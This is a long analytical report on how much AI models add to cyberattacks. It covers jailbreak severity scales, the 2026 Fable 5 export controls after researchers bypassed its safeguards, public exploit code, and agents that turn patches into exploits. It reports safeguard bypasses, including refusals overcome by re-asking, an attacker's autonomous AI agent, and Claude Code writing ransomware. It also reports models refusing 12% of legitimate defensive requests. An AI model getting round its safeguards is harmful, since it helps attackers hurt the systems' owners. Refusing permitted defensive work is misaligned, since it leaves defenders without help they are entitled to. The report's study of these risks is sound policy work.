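Anthropic built the same comparison into its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, published in July 2026. The scale rates jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

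An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, such as scanners, public collections of exploits and comparable models. The other measures are how many different tasks the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can learn of it. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it is widely known and works every time.

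The top score for capability gain, 4, goes to a jailbreak that produces expert-quality work or significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. Output full of false leads scores lower because the attacker still has to judge which leads are real. This makes sense for experts, but a scale based mainly on what experts gain may underrate help for novices. In the Tidewell example, the novice was the more dangerous person to help on 21 April.

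Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools and models can already do. Rapid7, a security company, dates the first fix to 10 December 2021 and gives the flaw a severity of 10, the maximum on the standard scale for software flaws. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would count as severe if no other tool or model could have found it then. A jailbreak with the same result today would have a capability gain of zero and therefore an overall rating of CJS-0.

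The severity of the flaw has stayed at 10, since a server that still runs the old version is as easy to take over as it was in 2021. A company deciding what its model may do needs both scores because they measure different things. Capability gain corresponds to the bracketed term in the formula, the difference between the two chances. The scale does not separately measure how many systems are exposed, although an assessor may raise a rating, but never lower it. For example, an assessor may raise the rating if the model has found a new critical flaw in widely used software.

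*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the ratings Anthropic gives some of its other examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases, as CJS-0 because the demonstration comes from common tutorials.

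A zero on this scale means that a model's failure to refuse gave the attacker nothing new. The safeguard therefore doesn't need urgent repair, but a zero doesn't mean that the model should comply.

The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a similar scale for the whole industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft rates jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four measures, with capability gain acting as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. In the article's example, black-market services already sell attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails, so a jailbreak that gets a model to carry one out scores zero unless the result is better than what an attacker could buy. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. It also says that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be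 harmful and that companies should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

### The export controls of June 2026

These scales grew out of a dispute over whether one model had given attackers anything new. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed a refusal in Fable 5. The model had identified several software flaws and written code that showed how to exploit one of them.

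On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that government officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, it acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline.

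This worry was reasonable. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities. Anthropic had also disclosed that UK AISI found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts on its own.

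Anthropic replied that it had found many weaker models could identify the same flaws. For the one demonstration of an exploit, it tried eight other models: five of its own, two from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.7. All eight reproduced the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If Anthropic is right, the bracket in the formula is about zero for everything in Amazon's report, and the number of exposed systems makes no difference.

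Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing flaws, raised a different objection after Anthropic privately showed her the research. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the model found flaws, repaired them and tested the repairs, as defenders do every day. She thinks nobody can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

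Her argument does not depend on what other models can do. Even if Fable 5 had been the only model capable of this work, it would have given defenders the same advantage. The formula has no term for what defenders gain, so a company that used the formula to decide what to refuse would have to subtract the harm that the same answers prevent. That harm is hard to estimate, but leaving it out treats it as zero.

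Moussouris had also seen export controls go wrong. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it accidentally covered disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. She was one of the US experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and they disputed that Fable 5 provided a unique uplift. CyberScoop notes that the government had not restricted a comparable offering from OpenAI.

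The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. According to Luta Security's post, Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the research, and her colleagues had signed without seeing it. They knew from their own work what other models could do, but they could not compare that with what Fable 5 had done. The claim that the reported outputs gave no uplift therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic badly wanted its models back on sale. However, the government had the report, could repeat the tests, and worked through the evidence with Anthropic before relenting.

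The tests also don't address part of the government's concern. A task that all eight models can do is too easy to show how the best model differs from the others. According to Moussouris, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The comparison shows that these outputs added nothing, but it can't show what the same bypass would have produced on a hard target, where Fable 5's underlying model is well ahead of Haiku 4.5.

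That requires evidence about the bypass itself. Anthropic says the bypass was narrow and opened up only a borderline task that the safeguards blocked out of caution. It also says nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. These claims are a more direct answer to the government than the test of eight models.

### What the settlement cost

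On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

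Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say by how much. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a small example. Its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks while writing the article, and the system handed the conversation to the older Opus 4.8.

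By Anthropic's own reasoning, this was a poor trade-off. The company had just argued that the behaviour gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from eight other models, which would make the jailbreak a CJS-0 on its own scale. It blocked the behaviour anyway, which made the model less useful to people debugging their own code. The best defence of the decision is that blocking harmless requests close to the boundary makes the harmful ones beyond it harder to reach. A more obvious explanation is that the company needed the government's agreement to sell its best model.

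The arrangement did not last long either. By September, Anthropic let every user search source code for flaws, so it now allowed much of what had led to Fable 5 being taken off the market in June.

### When each company points to the others

The baseline argument helped Anthropic in June, but any company can use it. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of success with the best model available, and every company promises never to add more than five percentage points to the best alternative. One company releases a model that gives the novice a 15% chance. This model is now the best alternative, so a competitor may release one that gives a 20% chance. After six such releases the novice's chance is 40%, four times what it was at the start, even though every company has kept its promise.

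In this way the permitted level can keep rising without anyone deciding that 40% is acceptable. The Forum's draft has a moving baseline by design, and Tom's Hardware notes that a zero in 2026 will probably not mean the same as a zero in 2028. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly notes that skills that are advanced now may become common defensive practice. A rising baseline may be harmless if defenders have adopted the same skills. But the baseline also rises when one company is careless, and careful companies can then cite the higher baseline. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas the same search had found none for Fable 5 at a cost of more than $14,200.

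Defenders of the baseline argument can reply that the alternatives exist whether or not anyone cites them. If a novice can already get an exploit from Grok, a refusal from Claude protects nobody and inconveniences the administrator who asks for the same thing. That is true of any single request, but it is less convincing as a policy, because companies can tighten the safeguards on models they run themselves. If each company assumes the others won't change and waits for them to act first, the alternative stays available.

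One fix would be to count only alternatives that nobody can withdraw, such as exploit code on public websites, ordinary scanners and models with public weights. A company could then no longer cite a competitor's weak safeguards. Anthropic's reply in June would still pass this stricter test because Kimi K2.7, an open model, reproduced the demonstration, though the other seven models would no longer count.

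It would also help if someone other than the companies chose the baseline. Resilient Cyber argues that a severity scale has a credibility problem when the companies whose models it rates also maintain it. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and judge how dangerous the unlocked content is, including whether people could already get it. With such a process, the comparison with other models might have come before the export controls instead of after.

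There is little sign so far that the ratchet has affected rules on exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI still refuse by default to write exploits, and neither has cited the other's behaviour as a reason to stop refusing. After the June dispute, Anthropic even blocked something it had shown to be available elsewhere. It did loosen its rules on finding flaws between July and September, but it said this was because people who have source code are more often defenders.

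### Small gains, speed and scale

A small uplift can also do a lot of harm if many people get it. Suppose 500 novices independently try to exploit Tidewell, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. A test that compared a few dozen people with and without the model would almost certainly show no difference. Yet the chance that at least one of the 500 succeeds rises from 39% to 95%, and the expected number of successful attackers rises from 0.5 to 3.

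The formula can handle this if one adds up the harm over all likely users. But companies usually assess a single jailbreak or conversation, where half a percentage point looks negligible. The sum matters less for an old flaw. In April 2029, most novices would succeed with the free tool anyway, and they would all be competing for the same 200 servers. Adding up the harm matters most in the first weeks after a patch, when there are thousands of targets and no public code.

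Measured uplift also depends largely on the deadline the assessor chooses. Suppose an expert needs ten days to build a Tidewell exploit alone and one hour with the model. Over a month, the expert succeeds either way, so the uplift is zero. Over the first day, the uplift is close to 100 percentage points. An earlier exploit can do more harm because all 10,000 servers are exposed on day one and hardly anyone is watching for attacks, while by day ten about 1,500 have the patch. An assessment based only on whether the attacker could eventually have succeeded without the model will therefore miss most of the harm. Anthropic's scale accounts for speed, since speeding up experts significantly can earn the top score for capability gain.

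Real attackers already seem to differ more in speed and scale than in knowledge. Anthropic examined 13,873 observations of malicious activity and could fit every one into existing categories of attack technique. The most dangerous attackers differed from the rest in behaviour that determined how fast and how widely they operated. The standard categories do not yet cover this behaviour. All of the activity involved techniques that somebody had already described, so a rule that permits whatever is public knowledge would have permitted much of it.

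The usual reply is that attackers can get speed and scale elsewhere, often more cheaply. On tasks that both models could solve every time, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Attackers have already used an open-weight model in a campaign against PaperCut, a print-management program. For tasks that cheap open models do reliably, a refusal by a more expensive closed model does little to limit scale.

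### How much open-weight models change

Nearly every reply to these objections cites open-weight models. Moussouris expected many foreign and open models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have caught up, and that nobody can keep strong hacking abilities away from attackers any longer.

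Open models set a baseline for what attackers already have, and nobody can lower it. The developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, and users can often reverse its training to refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. In the summer of 2026, the institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

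But four to seven months is still a gap, and it was wide for writing exploits. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model, with the best closed models. The testers told the models about 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked for an exploit for each. With their safeguards switched off, the best closed models wrote exploits that could run arbitrary code for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did this for none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

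These were all public flaws, so the result bears directly on whether an assistant should write exploits for them. If a novice can find no public exploit code for one of the 41 and their best alternative is Kimi K3, these figures suggest that unrestricted access to a leading closed model would raise their chance of a full exploit from about zero to about one in two, even though the flaw is public. In June, by contrast, an open model had matched Fable 5 in finding flaws and demonstrating an easy one. The argument that attackers could get the same help elsewhere was therefore good for those tasks, but it did not hold for a full browser exploit.

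The figures also go out of date quickly. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances. If open models have stayed four to seven months behind, they caught up with those two between August and November. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict this, because the April advances were so large. It also thought its tests slightly underestimated what open models could do, since it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

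Even a temporary gap has some value. UK AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. For a single flaw, the gap may cover most of the time that matters. Suppose only a leading closed model could write the Tidewell exploit on 14 April, and an open model could do so seven months later. By then nearly 95% of users would have installed the patch, so the closed model's refusal would have protected most of them even though attackers could now use the open model. The refusal would protect far fewer if somebody publicly posted a working exploit in the first week.

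## Public exploit code: how much exists and whom it helps

Researchers and attackers post exploit code on public websites for only a minority of flaws, and much of that code fails when someone else runs it.

### Where the code is

Exploit-DB is a public archive of exploit code. Metasploit is a free attack framework in which a tester picks a ready-made module, enters a target's address and runs it. Nuclei is a scanner that works from templates, which are short files that each describe how to check a server for one flaw. Researchers also post PoCs on GitHub, the main website for sharing source code.

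*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found that 24,133 of 192,035 CVEs had exploit code on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit at the end of 2022. Exploit-DB had code for 20,604, GitHub for 4,049 and Metasploit for 1,905, with some overlap. Metasploit's modules, which are the closest of the three to ready-to-use attack tools, covered only 1% of CVEs. By 2022 most new code was going to GitHub, which gained 1,591 exploits that year, compared with 196 for Exploit-DB and 94 for Metasploit.

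Other counts differ a lot, probably because researchers disagree about what to count. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 flaws. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gathered 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 sources, including the bug trackers of large software projects, and matched them to 49,667 CVEs. Nearly a third of those reports contain steps or inputs to try by hand instead of a program. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) defines public exploit code more narrowly, as a working demonstration of how to use a flaw.

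| Study | CVEs covered | What counted as public code | Share with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | 75,807 over six years | Public exploits | 4% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 192,035 up to the end of 2022 | Code on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit | 13% |
| Dang and colleagues | 234,982 up to July 2024 | PoC reports from 13 sources | 21% |
| Mosk | About 103,000 from January 2024 to March 2026 | Working demonstrations | About 4.5% |

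The security company VulnCheck, which draws on more than 500 sources, tracked more than 14,000 exploits for more than 10,000 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, according to *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026). That is over twice as many flaws as Mosk's figures imply for 27 months of disclosures. AI-generated PoCs account for part of the growth in exploits, but Condon describes much of that code as non-functional or fake.

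When exploit code is published, it often appears quickly. In Householder and colleagues' data the median time to publication was two days, though the mean was 91 because some exploits came out very late. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 12 days after disclosure for serious flaws in CISA's catalogue that had a public PoC. For a larger set of exploited flaws, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days. Their dates come from Exploit-DB and posts in chat channels, which would miss an earlier PoC published elsewhere, so 610 days probably overstates the wait a good deal.

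Flaws that attackers use are more likely than others to have public exploit code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date a public PoC for 36.4% of the exploited flaws they studied. Shoaib and colleagues had a Python PoC for at least 55% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue that were disclosed since 2019. So when someone asks an assistant to exploit a flaw that attackers care about, there is a roughly even chance that public code exists.

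### Why a published PoC is often not a weapon

Dang and colleagues tested how well public PoC reports work. They sampled 150 flaws with at least one report and asked people with more than three years of security experience to trigger each flaw using only the reports. This worked for 42 flaws (28%), and for 118 (79%) after repairs to the reports. Many reports left out the software version, the steps or the setup. In the full collection, only 0.8% described how to tell whether the attempt had worked.

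The repairs suggest what a language model can add to public code. For 27 flaws, the participants combined several incomplete reports. For the other 49, they used a model, which filled in missing details (37 flaws), diagnosed errors (9) or rewrote code that depended on obsolete software (3). The models named in the examples are versions of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than today's models. The study had no comparison group without a model, so these participants might have managed some of the 49 alone, though a novice would presumably have managed fewer.

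Combined with the 21% in the table, these results mean that about 6% of all CVEs had a PoC that worked as published, and about 17% had one that worked once repairs are included. The "it is already public" argument is strong for the 6%. For the other 11%, a PoC is public, but anyone who wants to use it still needs skill or help to repair it.

A laboratory test can be easier or harder than a real attack. The participants could choose and configure their own target, while an attacker has to take a server as it is. But they never reproduced 32 of the flaws, 22 of them because they could not set up the environment, in some cases because the old version was no longer available. An attacker does not have to set up the environment if the victim still runs the old version.

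Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker in China who let an AI agent look for targets on its own in May 2026. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, downloaded a public PoC for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 servers running Langflow and identified one as vulnerable, but the attack failed because the server lacked a setting that the exploit needs. The agent then chose a PoC for n8n, an automation tool, partly because 258 GitHub users had starred it. That attack failed too, because the exploit needs an upload form that works without a login, and the agent found none. The attacker had also copied a PoC for a flaw in Palo Alto's own firewall software, but it contained placeholder values and could not have worked.

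The same person, attacking manually, stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 servers. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable to it. Still, a better model could not have changed those servers' settings, which limits what adapting a PoC can achieve.

Public code can also improve within days. On 17 July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber published two flaws in WordPress, the website software. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that researchers released many PoCs almost immediately, but most could only attack the database on default installations. Later PoCs could run commands on any vulnerable site. Over the first 24 hours, the share of WordPress-using organizations with a vulnerable server exposed to the internet fell from 25% to 10%. An attacker who had the general exploit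 at the start would have found two and a half times as many exposed organizations as one who got it a day later. If a model can turn a limited PoC into a general one, most of the harm it adds comes in about the first day.

Some repositories are also dangerous to the people who download them. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) describes a manual review of about 200 repositories named after CVEs. Seven had disappeared, five of them along with their owners' accounts, and three contained suspicious code. The reviewer counted nearly all the rest as valid, but "valid" included scanners, patches and repositories with no functional code.

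### Whether publication causes attacks

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found evidence of attacks on 3.7% of 25,159 flaws published over two years. Jacobs and colleagues found attacks on 6.4% of all CVEs between July 2016 and the end of 2022, using network sensors that also record failed attempts. Condon found that about 1% of 2025 flaws had been attacked by the end of that year, though attackers had much less time to use them. Condon also reports that a third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Evidently, attackers don't need public code, and its release doesn't always lead to an attack.

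Public exploit code does help to predict attacks. The system that Jacobs and colleagues describe, also called EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days, and public exploit code is among its 1,477 inputs. Anyone deciding whether to publish an exploit, or whether a model should write one, needs to know why code and attacks go together, although a forecaster does not.

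A severe flaw in a popular program attracts both criminals and researchers who write proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs), so PoCs and attacks would appear together even if neither affected the other. Dang and colleagues found PoCs for 14% of critical flaws but only 4% of low-severity ones. Attacks can also come first, making a flaw famous and leading researchers to write PoCs for it.

Poor data can create a false link between publishing exploit code and attacks. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy first counted exploited flaws, 40% of their exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had added code to Exploit-DB, because a collecting program had recorded each entry as an attack. After they corrected this, the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Anyone who used the uncorrected data to test whether publication leads to attacks would have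 found thousands of cases where the two dates matched exactly.

Mosk's study comes closest to a natural experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, and the firms began to disclose many more flaws. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to large non-Chinese firms that did not yet have access, roughly matching the rise in disclosures. The number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

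This is good evidence that more exploit code does not automatically mean more exploited flaws, but weaker evidence that publishing code is harmless. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change. The numbers also count flaws rather than victims, so they would not show whether a public exploit let a thousand criminals use a flaw that only one group had been exploiting.

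Mosk thinks the pattern fits attackers with limited capacity who choose the most rewarding flaws. VulnCheck's data look similar. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. That is about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although the number of new CVEs had risen by 45% in six months.

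If attackers are limited by their capacity, these results are less reassuring about AI assistants than they seem. The attackers in Mosk's study did not have Mythos, and an assistant that writes exploits would do the repairing, adapting and testing of code that takes up part of attackers' capacity.

Exploit code also seems to help attackers more when it comes out before the patch. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied the 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited, out of more than 17,000 published that year. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* finds that defenders are ahead most of the time if the patch comes out before the exploit code, but lose much of this advantage if the code comes first. Bellis's *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap* puts the attackers' head start in the second case at 47 days. But Duo explains that "exploit code" here included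 code that attackers had developed themselves, so the 47 days combine the effect of publishing code with the effect of attackers developing their own before the patch.

Most plausibly, public exploit code speeds up and spreads attacks on flaws that attackers already want to exploit, and makes little difference to attacks on other flaws. The evidence is better for the second claim than for the first.

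### What defenders do with exploit code

The simplest defensive use is to check a patch. An administrator who installs Tidewell's update in May can send the malformed upload to a test copy of the server, and if the server still crashes, the update didn't work. Anthropic allows its public model to write such an input, so its ban on exploits doesn't prevent this check.

A detection rule searches a server's logs for signs that somebody has tried a particular exploit. Shoaib and colleagues studied 45 flaws, of which 37 eventually had a published rule. For 33 of those 37, proof-of-concept code was public before the first rule, with a median gap of 22 days. Attackers could use the code in the meantime, but defenders could also have used it to write the rule sooner.

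Shoaib and colleagues built a program, Encore, that does this automatically. It reads a PoC without running it, works out what traces the attack would leave in the victim's logs, and writes rules to detect them. In logs of attacks that used different exploit code, the rules detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. For 12 flaws, the rules could recognize the exploit itself, and they raised no false alarms on 27,081 legitimate and web-crawler requests. For the others, the rules mostly flagged requests to the vulnerable part of the software, which an analyst would still have to check.

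A written description is a poor substitute for the code. The public descriptions of these flaws contained only 5 of the 136 specific values, such as paths and file names, that Encore's rules look for. Some rules also need a real exploit, because a PoC that only crashes the server can't show what an intruder would do after getting in. However, the companies that write detection rules could get the code privately and give customers the finished rules. Writing these rules is therefore a good reason for some defenders to have exploit code early, but a weaker reason for everyone to have it.

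Defenders also use public code to decide what to fix first. They have to choose, because the companies in one study that Jacobs and colleagues cite fixed a median of 15.5% of their open flaws each month. Jacobs and colleagues estimate that patching critical flaws using EPSS can take an eighth of the work of a comparable strategy based on severity scores. If anyone can have a model produce fake PoCs that are plausible but broken for any CVE, defenders will learn less from code on GitHub about which flaws attackers can use.

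### What refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse real defensive work. The study collected 2,390 requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

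The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack, 34.3% about analyzing malware and 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those without them.

Students who said they were authorized were refused more often, 21.8% compared with 11.6%. This could partly be because people mention authorization when they ask for something that sounds dangerous. The researchers therefore removed the claim from refused requests, and the refusal rate for that set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of those requests might have succeeded on a second attempt even with the claim, so the claim's effect is probably smaller than the drop.

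These rates are outdated, because the models date from 2024 and companies have since added classifiers and access tiers. The study also counted vague answers as refusals and did not measure how much the refusals hindered the teams. But because every request came from a defender, it does show that a request's wording is a bad guide to its purpose. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models can also fail to refuse attackers who hide what they want. It proposes weighing how much a request contributes to an attack against how much it helps defence and how often legitimate users make it.

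One practitioner ran into both kinds of error within days. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to source code. The tool blocked the request as a cyber violation. Helton applied for verification and got access a few days later, on terms that still excluded ransomware, but Claude Code then wrote ransomware. One person's experience in April 2026 can't show how common either error was.

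### GitHub's rule of 2021

GitHub faced a version of this problem before AI models could write useful exploits. In March 2021 a researcher uploaded a PoC for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Microsoft had already disclosed that attackers were using the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code.

Security researchers objected. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal prevented defenders from studying the PoC, its consequences and ways to detect it, while attackers kept exploiting the flaws on a large scale. The attacks had started without this PoC, so removing it could not stop the groups behind them and could at most have slowed newcomers.

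In April 2021 GitHub asked for comments on a new policy that bans "actively harmful content" but welcomes "at-rest code" that supports security research (*A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, 2021). According to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021), GitHub also wanted the power to restrict legitimate research code when attackers were abusing it.

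GitHub released its final rule in June. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits* reports that GitHub now explicitly permits dual-use security technologies and content. According to The Hacker News (2021), GitHub takes exploits down only if attackers have built the repository or code directly into an active campaign, and it tries to contact the project's owner about any restriction. A working exploit may therefore stay up, depending on how people are using it.

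Part of this carries over to AI models. A company could let its model help with exploits for public flaws in general but suspend that help for flaws under active attack. The company could use CISA's catalogue to identify those flaws, though flaws often reach the catalogue after attacks have begun. But defenders most need to test their systems and write detection rules during active attacks, which was Tenable's complaint. A model can reduce this conflict in a way that a website can't, because it can write a detection rule or a safe check from a public PoC without handing over an exploit.

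Part of the case for leaving exploit code on GitHub is that everyone can see it. When a researcher posts an exploit, security companies can study it, write detection rules and raise the flaw's priority. An exploit that a model writes in a private conversation goes only to the user, and defenders don't learn that it exists unless the user or the AI company tells them. A private exploit also reaches fewer attackers than a public one, but a model can write thousands of them.

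GitHub hosts code that somebody has already written and could post elsewhere, whereas a model that repairs a broken PoC or makes it work on other versions may produce something new. A GitHub-style rule therefore makes most sense for requests that add little to public code, such as explaining a Metasploit module. It makes much less sense for repairing one of the many PoCs that don't work, or for the great majority of flaws, which have no public code, so an attacker would have to start from the description or the patch.

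## Turning a published patch into a working exploit

Most flaws have no public exploit code, so an attacker's best source is often the patch. A patch has to change how the program handles harmful input, so the change shows what that input looks like. Even if Tidewell's vendor left the flaw out of its release notes, the new length check would still be visible in the patch.

### The work between a patch and an exploit

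An attacker who has both versions of a program still has a lot to do, and any of these stages can fail.

| Stage | The work | Tidewell |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the change | Find the security fix among everything else that changed | A new length check, in an update that also redesigns the settings page |
| Infer the flaw | Work out what the old code did wrong | The old server trusted whatever length the uploader stated |
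| Trigger it | Make an input that reaches the faulty code and sets off the flaw | A malformed upload crashes the server |
| Gain control | Get something useful out of the flaw, despite the system's protections | The attacker's commands run on the server |
| Make it reliable | Get the same result every time, on other versions and settings | The exploit works on customers' servers |

The fix is easy to find if the source code is public and little else has changed. But *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of old and repaired programs, and the source code of a typical pair differs by about a thousand lines in 30 files. Finding the fix in compiled software is harder still, because compilation removes the names, comments and structure that make source code readable. Reverse engineers specialize in working out what a compiled program does.

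A real attack also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Xiao and colleagues think the shortage of reverse engineers held up exploit development more than any of these tasks. The hardest stage of exploit development is usually gaining control, because modern browsers and operating systems have protections meant to stop a crash from becoming anything worse. A specialist often needed days or weeks to find the flaw behind a compiled patch and write an exploit for it. The shortage of such specialists gave people who patched slowly some protection.

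### Automation before and after language models

The idea of automating this work is older than language models. In 2008, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible*, by Brumley and colleagues, used program analysis to generate exploits for five Microsoft programs from their patches. It warned that if a company distributes a patch gradually, the first people to receive it can attack those still waiting for it. Dawn Song worked on both this paper and *CyberBinGym*, which gave AI agents much the same task 18 years later.

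In 2024 Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent, which could use tools and work through many steps by itself, on 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE description and one (7%) without it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. The sample is small, but the agent did far better when it didn't have to work out the flaw for itself. In 2025 CVE-Genie, a system of several cooperating agents, reproduced about half of the CVEs it tried, at a few dollars each.

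In 2026, several studies gave agents the patch. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) used compiled updates for Linux software and tested only whether an agent could locate a change and infer the flaw. Of 20 security updates, the agent located the fix in 10 and named an acceptable cause in 11. It also received five pairs of files with no security fix, three of which contained ordinary changes, and did not invent a flaw in any.

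Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the triggering stage in *Patch-to-PoC*. They tested an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all from a Google program that pays researchers for exploits. For each flaw, the agent received the source code fix and had to crash the unrepaired kernel. It succeeded on 56 flaws in the first run and 64 over repeated runs. An attempt took an average of 19 minutes and cost $4.

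The agent did nearly as well on flaws fixed after its model's training data ended (52%) as on older ones (59%), so it was probably not just repeating published exploits from its training data. It also triggered six of the 13 flaws whose fixes came with vague notes that gave no sign anything could go wrong. Repairing flaws silently may therefore protect users less than maintainers hope.

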